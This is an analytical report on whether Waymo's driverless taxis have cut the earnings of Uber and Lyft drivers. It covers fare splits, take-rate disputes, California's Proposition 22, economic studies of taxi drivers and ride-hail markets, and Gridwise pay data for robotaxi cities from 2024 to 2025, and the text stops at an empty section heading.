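# Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides and human ride-hail drivers

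## How ride-hail drivers are paid and how Waymo sells its rides

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver in the car. In March 2026 it said it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities. In those cities it competes with people who drive for Uber and Lyft, the two big American ride-hailing companies. Uber and Lyft match riders with people who drive their own or rented cars, usually as independent contractors rather than employees. They set both the rider's fare and the driver's pay. They have also sold or serviced Waymo's rides while competing with it.

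Whether robotaxis have hurt ride-hail drivers depends partly on how many passengers Waymo took from them and partly on how drivers earn their income. A driver can earn less because each ride pays less, or because the waits between rides get longer, even if pay per ride stays the same or rises.

### Where the fare goes

The rider's money goes to the driver, the platform, an insurer, and the governments and airports that charge taxes and fees. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) gives the split for six test trips that Mohamed Drissi, an Uber driver in Portland, Oregon, made for the consumer group Consumer Reports. The fares came to about $126. Drissi got $66, Uber got $58.41, and the rest went to city and airport fees. Uber's part included the charge for insurance, so how much Uber "keeps" depends on whether that charge is counted.

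Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance. In 2022 it began moving many cities to a system in which software sets the rider's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its share of the fare varies. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) describes an early trip in Columbus, Ohio, that brought the driver $14.55 and Uber $13.49, though Uber said the driver's trips were not necessarily representative. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) explains that the driver's pay depends in part on the distance to the pickup. The rider's price is fixed before any driver accepts the trip, so Uber keeps more of the fare when a nearby driver takes it.

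Gridwise, a data company, calculates national averages from drivers' own trip records. Its *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) puts the average Uber price at $24.62 a trip and Uber's platform fee, the part it keeps, at $5.30. Lyft's average price is $19.83 and its fee is $3.11. Across both platforms, drivers grossed an average of $15.78 a trip and $24.41 per working hour.

These figures can't be combined into one typical fare. Subtracting $15.78 for the driver and $5.30 for Uber from the average Uber price leaves $3.54 for insurance and taxes, about 14% of the fare. But Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026) puts insurance alone at 21% of what riders pay, which would be $5.17. The same subtraction for Lyft leaves 94 cents. The figures don't match because the pay figure combines both platforms' trips, the prices and fees are specific to each company, and the insurance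 figure comes from a report that covers only through the first quarter. The average prices are also well above the price of an ordinary ride, because long trips and premium cars raise them. Half of Uber's trips cost $18.01 or less, and half of Lyft's cost $14.99 or less.

Insurance's share of the fare varies widely by state, which matters because Waymo operates in several. Uber put it at 31% of the average fare in California in December 2025, 22% in Georgia and 15% in Texas. PropertyCasualty360's *Uber's battle against legal system abuse* (2026) gives a national figure of roughly 10%, with a peak of 47% in Los Angeles County. That 10% is hard to reconcile with Gridwise's 21% or with Uber's own list, where none of the seven states falls below 14%, although Uber elsewhere puts Massachusetts and Washington, DC, under 5%.

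### Pay per trip and pay per hour

A driver's gross hourly pay, meaning what the platform pays per hour worked before any expenses, is the product of two things:

**gross hourly pay = trips per hour × pay per trip**

Gridwise's national averages of $24.41 in gross hourly pay and $15.78 per trip imply about 1.55 trips per hour, or one every 39 minutes. If pay per trip rose 5%, to $16.57, but trips per hour fell 10%, to 1.39, gross hourly pay would still fall 5.5%, to $23.07. For small changes, adding the two percentages gives a rough estimate of the change in hourly pay, in this case a 5% drop.

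Gridwise found that pay per trip rose 7.6% nationally and pay per hour rose 7.3% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, so trips per hour hardly changed. One would expect the two measures to diverge in a city where robotaxis take a share of the rides, so record pay per trip there is weak evidence that drivers are doing well.

Drivers may complete fewer trips per hour without waiting more, because their rides may have become longer. Utilisation, the share of online time that a driver spends on trips, helps show whether waiting has increased. A driver who completes 1.55 trips an hour at 22 minutes each is busy for 34 minutes of the hour. At 1.39 trips of 25 minutes each, the driver is busy for 35 minutes, so waiting has not increased even though trips per hour have fallen by a tenth. If the rides had stayed at 22 minutes, busy time would have dropped to 31 minutes and the driver would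 have waited longer.

### From gross to net, and who pays for waiting

Drivers pay for fuel, tyres, repairs, personal insurance and eventually another car out of their gross pay, then pay tax on what remains. The US tax authority's standard mileage rate is a common estimate of the vehicle costs, and Terms.Law's *Delivery Driver Wages* gives it as 67 cents a mile for 2024. At that rate, a driver who covers 20 miles in an hour, including those without a passenger, would spend $13.40 and keep about $11 of Gridwise's $24.41 before tax. Someone with an old hybrid will keep more, since the rate includes a good deal of depreciation.

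An estimate for Minnesota is consistent with this. *Minnesota's Rideshare Workforce* (Schwitzer, 2026), written for an advocacy group worried about driverless cars, estimates that the state's roughly 12,000 drivers earn $209 million a year and spend $211 million on expenses. The $209 million is presumably what drivers keep after expenses, since their expenses would otherwise exceed their pay. If so, expenses take about half of their gross pay.

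Because drivers cover the cost of running their cars, a fall in gross pay cuts their net pay by a larger percentage. In the example above, the driver's gross pay fell by $1.34 an hour, or 5.5%. If the car costs as much to run as before, net pay falls from about $11.01 to $9.67 an hour, or 12%.

Contractors differ from employees most in whether they are paid for waiting. An employer pays workers on shift even when they have nothing to do, but a ride-hail platform generally pays by the trip. An extra driver waiting with the app open therefore costs the platform little or nothing and shortens the wait for riders, while the driver goes unpaid. Even before robotaxis were common, drivers spent 28% to 33% of their time on the apps waiting, according to IVN, which cited studies from 2020.

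California, where Waymo does much of its business, guarantees ride-hail drivers a minimum level of pay under Proposition 22. This 2020 ballot measure classed app-based drivers as contractors and exempted the platforms from the ordinary minimum wage. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies spent more than $200 million to pass it, according to Peterson (2026), in *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, an openly hostile account. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7453*, a driver's earnings over a pay period of at most 14 days, including bonuses but not tips or tolls, must reach 120% of the local minimum wage for "engaged time" plus a sum for each engaged mile. If earnings fall short, the company pays the difference.

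Engaged time runs from when the driver accepts a request until the ride ends or someone cancels it, and excludes waiting for the next request, according to Terms.Law's *Gig Worker Pay Disputes FAQ (2026)*. SuperCalc's *Prop 22 Calculator* gives an example using the 2026 rates of a $16.90 minimum wage and 37 cents a mile. For 30 engaged hours and 400 engaged miles, the floor is $608.40 for time plus $148 for mileage, or $756.40, so a driver who earned $650 gets another $106.40.

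Suppose that driver also waited 15 hours, a third of the time online. Spread over all 45 hours, the guarantee comes to $16.81 an hour before expenses, a little below the minimum wage. If the waiting grows to 20 hours, the hourly figure falls to $15.13, because the total guarantee stays the same. The guarantee protects drivers against badly paid rides but not against getting too few rides, which is the more obvious danger from robotaxis.

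The platforms had a reason for not paying for waiting time. They promoted the measure to voters as a way for drivers to keep their own hours and use several apps at once. If they paid for waiting, a driver with both Uber and Lyft open could in principle collect from each while turning down rides from both, and the companies would soon limit who could log on and when. That is a fair point about incentives, but it still leaves drivers waiting unpaid when there are too many of them for the rides available.

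The two sides' estimates from the time of the vote differ widely because they measured different things. EPI's *Comparing worker rights under AB5 and Proposition 22* cites work by Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich at Berkeley, who valued the guarantee at $5.64 an hour, the least the law would allow. This minimum matters more when demand for human drivers weakens. The Yes campaign's release, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services' *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California's minimum wage*, cites a UC Riverside study that predicted average earnings of $25.61 to $27.58 an hour after accounting for expenses and waiting time.

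### How much Uber keeps

The best-known critic of Uber's pricing is Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, who made an earlier version of the argument in a 2025 study, *How Uber Became a Cash-Generating Machine*. In June 2026 Sherman published an analysis of nine years of trip records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 Uber trips. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reported the main finding, that Uber's share of the fare had risen from no more than 20% a decade earlier to more than 50% in some cities. Consumer Reports (2026) found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of the fare in its tests. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by the labour advocacy group NELP, put both companies' average share at around 40%.

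Uber says it keeps about 20%. Gridwise, which has no obvious reason to favor Uber, reports figures that put the share at 21.5% ($5.30 of $24.62). The same calculation puts Lyft's platform fee rate at about 16%.

Insurance accounts for most of the gap between Uber's and its critics' figures for the company's share of fares. The critics count everything the driver does not get, except taxes and airport fees, as Uber's share. Uber subtracts insurance costs first, arguing that states require the coverage. Adding Gridwise's 21% for insurance to its 21.5% for the fee gives about 43%, which is at the bottom of Consumer Reports' range.

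Sherman's 50% figure is harder to explain by insurance costs. The three drivers work in Texas and Florida, where Uber says insurance takes only 15% and 17% of the fare. After those costs, Uber still has about a third of the fare. The three long-serving drivers may be unusual, though, since they came to Sherman through GigU, an app for analysing earnings, and were not chosen at random. Uber's complaint about Consumer Reports also has some merit. The testers put riders and drivers a few feet apart, so the drivers earned almost nothing for the pickup and Uber's share came out high.

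Critics also question whether the insurance charge reflects the cost of insurance. Uber passes much of the money to Aleka, an insurance company that it owns, and Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy group, says Uber was in effect paying itself at a rate it set. Benzinga reported that Sherman looked at 120 rides by one driver in one car on the same route between Ithaca and Syracuse airport, and found that the charge for insurance and operations ranged from $13.75 to $50. Jalopnik quotes Uber as saying that the amount "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs". If some of that charge is margin, the 20% figure is too low.

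From here on, this report uses Gridwise's definition of "platform fee", which excludes insurance. Using the same definition throughout matters more for tracking changes over time than which definition is chosen.

### How Waymo's business differs

Waymo has no driver to share a fare with. It owns its cars but contracts out much of the daily work on them. According to Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, a company called Moove handles vehicle operations, charging and maintenance. In most of Waymo's cities, riders book through its own app and pay it directly. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo instead supplied cars to Uber's app from 2025, so riders who requested an Uber there could get a robotaxi.

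Waymo also bears the cost of its idle cars, whereas Uber drivers bear the cost of their own idle time. Asplund puts a converted Jaguar at around $150,000, with purpose-built successors expected to cost less than $50,000, and Waymo bears that cost whether or not the car has a passenger. Demand for rides at the daily peak is about four times demand at the trough. Uber and Lyft cope because drivers go home when it is quiet, but Waymo can't save on depreciation by taking cars off the road. According to Asplund, it therefore keeps its fleets small and aims them at the busiest periods, the weekday morning and evening rushes, and even so has utilisation of about 35%, against 55% for Uber.

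Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes research with a similar conclusion, that platforms are for now more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators. This is less reassuring for drivers than for Uber's shareholders, because Waymo targets the rush hours, when drivers would otherwise wait least between rides.

### Who collects the figures

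The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes robotaxi ride counts, but no public body publishes figures on driver pay across all of Waymo's cities. Much of the evidence comes from two companies that sell data.

Gridwise calculates drivers' trips per hour, utilisation, pay, tips and trip distance from trip records. Its *Mobility Data*, which markets the data to investors and hedge fund managers, reports a median error of 0.97% in predicting Uber's gross profit over four quarters, against 1.30% for Wall Street's consensus. This is decent evidence that the national totals are sound, but weaker evidence about pay in one city, where the sample is smaller. Uber disputed Gridwise's findings for 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026).

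YipitData tracks riders, and its customers also include investors. It has a panel of Americans whose emailed receipts show what they bought, so it can follow one person from Uber to Waymo, which Gridwise cannot. But its samples can be small. *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 people who had taken up Waymo with 9,493 Uber riders in the same markets who never had, and YipitData describes the 268 as unusually heavy early adopters.

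Receipts don't show what a driver earned. Averages from Gridwise's records leave out drivers who quit, because those drivers stop generating trips. If enough drivers leave a city, the remaining rides are split among fewer people, and hourly pay can recover even though the lost work hasn't returned.

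## 2020 to 2024: the first driverless rides and what they were expected to do to drivers

Waymo began offering rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel in case the software failed. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to everyone. It began operating in San Francisco in late 2022 and opened to the general public there in June 2024, according to Park's *Amid Waymo’s rise in LA, experts consider positive and negative repercussions* (2025). Los Angeles followed in November 2024, with about 100 cars in a 79-square-mile area between Santa Monica and downtown.

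For most of this period robotaxis were a curiosity. Waymo did not reach 100,000 paid rides a week until August 2024, when its weekly rides were double the figure for May (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*). By then its main rival, General Motors' Cruise, had taken its driverless cars off the road after one ran over a pedestrian.

Uber and Lyft had expected to move faster. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* describes Lyft's plan for a robotaxi service in Miami by the end of 2021 and Uber's hope of having autonomous cabs by 2024. Both companies saw robotaxis as a way to shed their largest cost, drivers' pay. In 2023, Uber began offering robotaxi rides in Phoenix, using Waymo's cars rather than its own.

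So few driverless cars were on the road that economists had little to measure. Predictions about ride-hail drivers relied on theory and on Uber's effect on taxi drivers a decade earlier.

### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Uber opened in nearly every large American city between 2010 and 2015, but at different times, so researchers could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) makes this comparison for the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. It uses the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey of one in every hundred Americans that covers occupation, hours and income.

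Using a method called difference-in-differences, the economists took the change in taxi drivers' earnings after Uber came to a city and subtracted the change over the same years in cities without Uber. This removes the effects of anything that hit every city at once, such as a recession, and of any permanent differences between cities, but not the effects of a local boom that coincided with Uber's arrival. As a check, they also compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers in the same city, whose work Uber hadn't affected.

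Hourly earnings fell by about 10% after Uber came for taxi drivers who worked for an employer, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 17%. When the economists allowed each city its own trend over time, the estimate shrank to about 8%, and they could no longer rule out zero effect. Self-employed drivers seemed to earn more, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on, and the group included Uber's own drivers. In the journal version, Berger and colleagues (2018) estimate a fall of about 10% for existing taxi drivers and add further tests, including one that uses Google search data to estimate how widely people in each city used Uber.

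They found no sign of a decline in employment. The total amount of taxi work rose by about 8% in the 2017 estimates, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a 24% rise. The University of Oxford's *The Uber effect* quotes Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the three economists, as saying that "traditional jobs have not been displaced", which is slightly stronger than the estimates support. Earnings probably fell because taxi drivers kept working but carried fewer people. In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell 65% between 2012 and 2014.

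*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) points out a serious weakness in the study. The study's figures for all drivers mix people who were driving taxis before Uber with people who joined because of Uber. Its figures for employees avoid that problem but miss most taxi drivers, because the industry had about 163,000 self-employed drivers in 2010 and only about 42,000 employees. More than half of the employees in the occupation didn't work for taxi or limousine companies. The 10% figure is therefore reasonable evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size.

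The employment finding is close to useless as a forecast for robotaxis, because Uber created a lot of driving work that taxi drivers could take up when they lost passengers to it. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024) puts the number of one-person taxi and limousine businesses, a category that includes Uber drivers, at just over 200,000 in 2013 and more than 1.3 million in 2019. Waymo's cars don't need drivers, so people who lose passengers to Waymo can't switch to driving for it.

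The fall in earnings is more relevant, since it came from competition for the same passengers. But Uber could add thousands of drivers to a city without buying a car, while Waymo has to pay for every vehicle, so its pressure on drivers would probably build more slowly. Uber also attracted new riders, and robotaxis might too if they became much cheaper. *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* suggests that ride-hailing could then grow well beyond its present 0.4% of American trips. In 2024, however, Waymo charged about as much as Uber and Lyft, or more.

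### Why hourly pay might recover

A fall in hourly pay may not last if drivers can leave. The best evidence comes from Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023). *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* studied Uber's fare changes in 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and owned shares in it, which is a reason for some caution, but their ties to the company also gave the study Uber's own records of hours and trips rather than survey data.

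When Uber raised the basic fare in a city, drivers immediately earned more per hour. They then drove more, other people started driving, and the higher price put off some riders. With more drivers and fewer trips, each driver spent more of the hour waiting, and after about eight weeks hourly pay was roughly back where it had started. A 10% fare increase cut utilisation by about 7% and left hourly pay only 0.7% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

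Economists call the underlying idea free entry. Almost anyone with a suitable car can start driving for Uber and stop whenever they like. People join when driving pays better than their alternatives and leave when it pays worse, so hourly pay keeps returning to what drivers could earn elsewhere. *Labor Market Equilibration*, an earlier version of the paper by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, described the supply of drivers as "highly elastic", meaning that a small change in pay leads to a large change in hours.

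To see what this implies for robotaxis, suppose the drivers in a city work 1,000 hours and complete 1,500 trips at $15 each, earning $22,500 in total, or $22.50 an hour. Robotaxis then take 15% of the trips, leaving 1,275. If the drivers keep working the same hours, they share $19,125, and pay falls to about $19.13 an hour. Some then leave because they think they can do better elsewhere, which spreads the remaining trips over fewer hours. Once the total falls to 850 hours, pay is back at $22.50 an hour.

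Anyone who looked only at hourly pay would then conclude that robotaxis had done drivers no harm. But 150 hours of work have gone, and so has $3,375 of income. Drivers as a group lose that $3,375 however many of them leave, because the trips have gone either way. What their willingness to leave determines is whether the loss appears as lower pay or as less work:

| How drivers respond to lower pay | Hours worked | Hourly pay | Total pay |
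|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1,000 | $19.13 | $19,125 |
| Each 1% fall in pay cuts hours by about 1% | 922 | $20.74 | $19,125 |
| Each 1% fall in pay cuts hours by about 3% | 885 | $21.60 | $19,125 |
| Drivers leave until pay recovers fully | 850 | $22.50 | $19,125 |

The fare study supports the bottom rows, but drivers can absorb a fare change more easily than competition from robotaxis. Most of the changes that Hall and colleagues studied were cuts, which bring in new riders who help fill drivers' time. Their figures imply that after a 10% cut, hours worked would fall by only 4% or 5%, with busier drivers making up the rest. When robotaxis take 15% of the trips, no new riders replace them, so drivers' hours have to fall by 15% before pay recovers.

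### Drivers who can't easily leave

The free-entry argument understates the harm to drivers who have no comparable work to move to. It depends on drivers leaving when other work pays as well, in which case they lose little. Drivers without that option either take worse work or keep driving, which holds down pay for everyone. Someone who borrowed money to buy a car for Uber still owes the monthly payment after quitting, and may well drive more hours when pay drops.

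Tax records allow a partial test, because they cover the same taxi drivers from before Uber came until 2016. Abraham and colleagues used these records to split the drivers into two roughly equal groups, those who had earned more than $12,000 from driving in 2010 and those who had earned less. In cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, low earners were 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year once Uber had been there for four years. High earners were no more likely to quit than before, but they earned almost 7% less a year than they otherwise would have, a loss of about $1,200. The low earners who stayed lost a little over $600 a year.

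Many drivers left, as the free-entry argument predicts, but pay for those who stayed hadn't recovered after four years. Hourly pay may have fallen further than annual pay, since a rough estimate from drivers' expense claims suggests they were driving about 80 more miles a week. Few of those who left took other work, according to NBER's summary of the research.

This evidence isn't decisive against free entry. New Uber drivers kept arriving throughout those years, so taxi drivers were adjusting to a growing shock, and Waymo's expansion could have the same effect. Taxi drivers also tend to be more committed to the job than people who drive for Uber a few evenings a week. But the high-earning taxi drivers, who stayed and took the loss, look a lot like today's full-time Uber drivers.

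Full-time drivers may also lose a larger share of their trips than part-time drivers. Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that if robotaxis serve the steady all-day demand and leave the peaks to people, the minority who drive full time will suffer most. Suppose a city has 1,000 rides an hour at its busiest and 250 at its quietest, and a robotaxi fleet can handle 100. If the fleet runs all day, it takes 10% of the rides at the peak and 40% in the quietest hours. Someone who drives only in the evening rush would barely notice, but someone who drives ten hours a day would lose a larger share of trips. The pattern would differ if Waymo kept its cars mainly for the rush hours, as Asplund's analysis for Sacra suggests it does.

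The worked example also assumes that pay per trip stays at $15, but the platforms don't have to keep it there. If Uber responded to a price war by cutting pay to $13.50, hourly pay would return to $22.50 only after enough drivers had left to bring total hours down to 765. If so many drivers left that riders began waiting too long, Uber would have reason to raise pay. Tunay Tunca, a professor at the University of Maryland, told Maryland Smith that platforms control the number of drivers on the street by changing how much of each fare they pass on.

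### Models with drivers and robotaxis in the same market

Since 2024, researchers have published several mathematical models of cities where human drivers and robotaxis serve the same riders. Most of these models assume that drivers are free to leave, so they can't show whether that is true. According to *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), they usually have each driver compare expected earnings from the platform with a fixed sum available elsewhere. The models are more useful for working out what a platform would do once it had both human drivers and robotaxis.

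*The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) considers a platform that controls a robotaxi fleet and also hires human drivers, who choose whether to work and where to wait. Robotaxis can replace drivers and push down their pay. But drivers tend to wait where they hope for the best fares, which isn't always where riders need them. A platform that can station its own cars anywhere can change where it pays drivers to go, and so waste less of their time. In some cases this benefit is large enough that the platform hires more drivers and their effective pay rises. Whether that happens depends on what robotaxis cost and which cars get priority for ride requests.

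Ride-hail companies could control the size and location of a driverless fleet, but Uber and Lyft didn't decide how many cars Waymo bought in its early years, and they had no say over where those cars went in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

*On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* finds that any platform using both people and robotaxis has to give its drivers enough trips to keep them from leaving, so some robotaxis may sit idle while people carry passengers. This protects drivers for as long as the platform needs them, but it also gives a robotaxi owner a reason to demand a guaranteed number of rides or to prefer its own app.

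Higher pay doesn't necessarily help drivers either. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) presents a model in which raising drivers' pay can leave fewer people driving. Because drivers now cost more, the platform buys more robotaxis, which take some of their trips. Drivers who earn more per trip but get fewer trips may then quit. This result depends on the platform being able to buy robotaxis, which is more plausible for the future than for 2024. If platforms can buy them, a minimum rate per trip meant to protect drivers could push some of them out of the work.

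*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) compares a shared app with separate ones, and a single robotaxi company with several. San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo runs its own app, are closest to the case with separate apps. Splitting riders and cars between apps makes matching less efficient, because the nearest available car is farther away. If there is also only one robotaxi company, and human drivers readily come and go, fares can end up higher than if there were no robotaxis at all. Cheaper technology therefore wouldn't guarantee cheaper rides, and without cheaper rides there is less reason to expect the market to grow enough to make up for the trips drivers lose.

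*Evolution of Ride Services*, by Noh, Tunca and Xu, also treats robotaxi operators and ride-hail platforms as separate companies. Maryland Smith's account of the platforms' advantage over robotaxi operators is based on this research. But the paper also finds that the total number of available vehicles can fall when a robotaxi company enters the market, which must mean that more human drivers leave than robotaxis arrive. Uber could do well after such a change, even with a much smaller workforce.

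Ride-hail service could suffer during the transition if human drivers leave before there are enough robotaxis to replace them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a simulation by Castro, Gao and Martin, based on 1.1 million midday trips in New York in January 2020, that predicted how drivers would respond to different numbers of robotaxis. The researchers concluded that service could drop sharply unless ride-hailing companies changed how they assign rides and were careful about drivers' pay and opportunities.

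In these models, small changes in who owns the cars or who assigns the rides can turn a loss for drivers into a gain, so a confident prediction in either direction is hard to defend. None of the models estimates what drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco lost.

### What drivers in Los Angeles said

When Park interviewed drivers in Los Angeles in January 2025, two months after Waymo opened there to the public, they were worried about robotaxis but not yet losing much work to them. Sergio Avedian, a driver who also writes for the trade publication The Rideshare Guy, said "the demand is still there" because Waymo had too few cars. He thought Waymo's fleet of about 100 would need five to eight years to grow large enough to disrupt the more than 100,000 people who drive for Uber in Los Angeles County.

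The number of rides supports Avedian's point that Waymo was still small. Waymo gave a little over 300,000 rides in California in August 2024. Human drivers averaging one and a half trips an hour would have needed about 200,000 hours to provide them, the work of about 1,300 drivers at 35 hours a week. Even that estimate assumes that every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have ridden with a human ride-hail driver. Most of the rides were presumably in San Francisco, so drivers there had more cause for concern than drivers in Los Angeles.

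Auyon Siddiq, an assistant professor at UCLA who studies the industry, was more worried about prices. Without drivers to pay, robotaxi companies could eventually cut fares enough to start a price war, which could reduce profits for every company. Drivers might then earn less per trip even before Waymo took many of their passengers.

The drivers' accounts also suggest that leaving ride-hailing may not have been easy. Shane Watson, who was 48, turned to it as the only option after losing a job in 2021. Avedian said that Uber and Lyft had come to rely on immigrants and on workers with few other choices. Two accounts are too few to represent 100,000 drivers, but if many were in Watson's position, a loss of trips would lower their hourly pay for longer than the eight weeks in the fare study.

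Avedian complained mainly about the platforms. Avedian made around $60 an hour when starting to drive full time in Los Angeles eight years earlier, but by January 2025 could barely make $25, while fuel and repairs cost more. Nearly all of that drop in earnings came before Waymo opened to the public in the city.

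## 2025: Waymo passes Lyft in San Francisco and the first pay figures appear

By April 2025, Waymo was taking 27% of riders' spending in the part of San Francisco it served, up from almost nothing in August 2023. This estimate, in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes from YipitData's panel of more than a million American email accounts and counts only paid rides.

Lyft's share of the San Francisco market fell from 34% in August 2023 to 22% at the end of 2024, level with Waymo's, while Uber's fell from 66% to 55%, according to Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025). By June 2025 Waymo had passed Lyft, and Uber still had more than half the market, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*.

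### What the 27% is a share of

YipitData's figure covers only rides that began and ended inside Waymo's service area, which excludes trips to the airport and to Oakland. Waymo couldn't provide those trips in early 2025, so leaving them out raises its share. Airport trips bring in 15% of Uber's gross bookings, according to the local site Underscore_SF. If the same is true of all ride-hailing in San Francisco, adding airport trips back would cut Waymo's share from 27% to about 23%. Adding other rides to and from the rest of the Bay Area would cut it further.

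Waymo's 27% is also a share of spending, and Waymo typically charged more than Uber. If its average fare was 20% above its rivals', its share of rides would be about 24%.

Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used card spending to put Waymo at just over 14% of San Francisco's ride-hail dollars in the first two weeks of January 2025, compared with YipitData's figure of around 22%. Part of the difference is probably that Earnest Analytics counted a wider market. But both companies put Uber at about 55%, while Earnest Analytics had Lyft at 31% and YipitData had it at 22%. For a wider market alone to explain this, Lyft would need almost half of all spending outside Waymo's area, and it had only about a third of the spending inside that area before Waymo arrived. Some of the gap must come from differences between the two samples, so 27% is best read as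 the top of a range.

### Lyft's argument that robotaxis add rides

Lyft said the market had grown, which would reduce the harm to drivers of losing a quarter of it. In March 2025 Jeremy Bird, Lyft's head of driver relations, wrote that ride-hailing in Phoenix and San Francisco had grown faster than the national average because robotaxis "grow the pie". He argued in *Lyft's autonomous revolution* (Bird, 2025) that more cars mean shorter waits, which persuade people to take more rides, including rides with human drivers. Bird also thought many robotaxi passengers were trying one for the novelty and wouldn't change their everyday habits. Lyft therefore expected little effect on drivers' earnings in the short term.

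Bird's post has no growth figures, but the growth its argument requires can be calculated from Waymo's share. If Waymo has 27% of the spending, Uber and Lyft share 73%. For that 73% to equal everything riders spent before Waymo arrived, total spending in the area would have to be 37% higher than in August 2023. Growing somewhat faster than the rest of the country wouldn't be enough unless spending elsewhere was also rising rapidly. Lyft's share fell from 34% to 22% by the end of 2024, so the market would have had to grow by 55% for Lyft's bookings there to stay level.

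Some of Waymo's rides surely were new, and a market share can't tell us how many. Drivers' pay is a more direct test.

### July 2024 to July 2025

At first Gridwise saw no effect on pay. Its chief executive, Ryan Green, said in Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (April 2025) that drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix were as busy as before and that their incentives hadn't changed.

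Gridwise's first report on robotaxi cities, in September 2025, found that gross hourly pay fell between July 2024 and July 2025 in all four cities it examined but rose slightly nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. A second report, in January 2026, compared the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024. The table shows the pay figures from both reports and the change in utilisation from the first.

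| | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Utilisation, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −1.7% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | no fall |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −0.4% |
| National | +1.0% | −2.9% | +1.8% |

If Waymo was hurting drivers by taking their passengers, drivers should have spent more time waiting for trips. Waiting time increased much more in Los Angeles than elsewhere. In San Francisco, where Waymo was strongest, utilisation fell about as much as it did nationally. Drivers in Austin and Phoenix were slightly busier than a year earlier but earned less per hour, so their pay per hour on trips must have fallen.

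Smaller bonuses probably explain some of that. Incentive pay per trip fell 47.1% nationally and more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix, but only about 33% in Austin. Green said in April that incentives hadn't changed, which is hard to explain unless the platforms made most of these cuts in the following three months. The Rideshare Guy thinks the platforms could offer less because they had plenty of drivers. That may be right nationally, but drivers' waits got shorter in Austin and Phoenix, where a surplus of drivers should have made them longer.

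### The last quarter of 2025

The January report added Atlanta. Gridwise (2026) found that trips per hour had fallen 5.32% in the five robotaxi cities, compared with 2.56% nationally. The decline was steeper than the national average in four of the five cities, and reached nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* lists the pay decline in each city.

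Together, the figures for trips and hourly pay imply that pay per trip rose by about 7% in Los Angeles and 4.5% nationally. Hourly pay, however, did worse in Los Angeles than it did nationally.

Utilisation fell almost equally in the five robotaxi cities (2.5%) and nationally (2.1%). If drivers were busy for nearly as much of each hour but completed noticeably fewer trips, each trip must have taken longer, by about 3% in the robotaxi cities and 0.5% nationally. On these averages, waiting accounts for only about a seventh of the gap in trips per hour, and longer trips account for the rest. Quartz reported the utilisation figures but still concluded that drivers in every robotaxi city spent the difference waiting for passengers who had gone to Waymo.

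Competition from Waymo could explain why the trips got longer. Its public service kept to city streets for most of 2025, so it competed mainly for short rides, and human drivers kept the long ones to the airport and the suburbs. Drivers would then complete fewer trips an hour but earn more for each, so they would not necessarily be worse off. But heavier traffic would also lengthen trips, and so would short-distance riders giving up ride-hailing because of the price. The fall in trips per hour was the headline of Gridwise's release, but the fall in hourly pay is better evidence of harm.

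The change in hourly pay also depends on whether bonuses are counted. Quartz reports that base pay per hour, excluding bonuses, fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Total pay per hour didn't fall in Austin, so larger bonuses must have made up the difference. In Phoenix, base pay didn't fall, but total pay fell slightly.

### What the gap with the nation can establish

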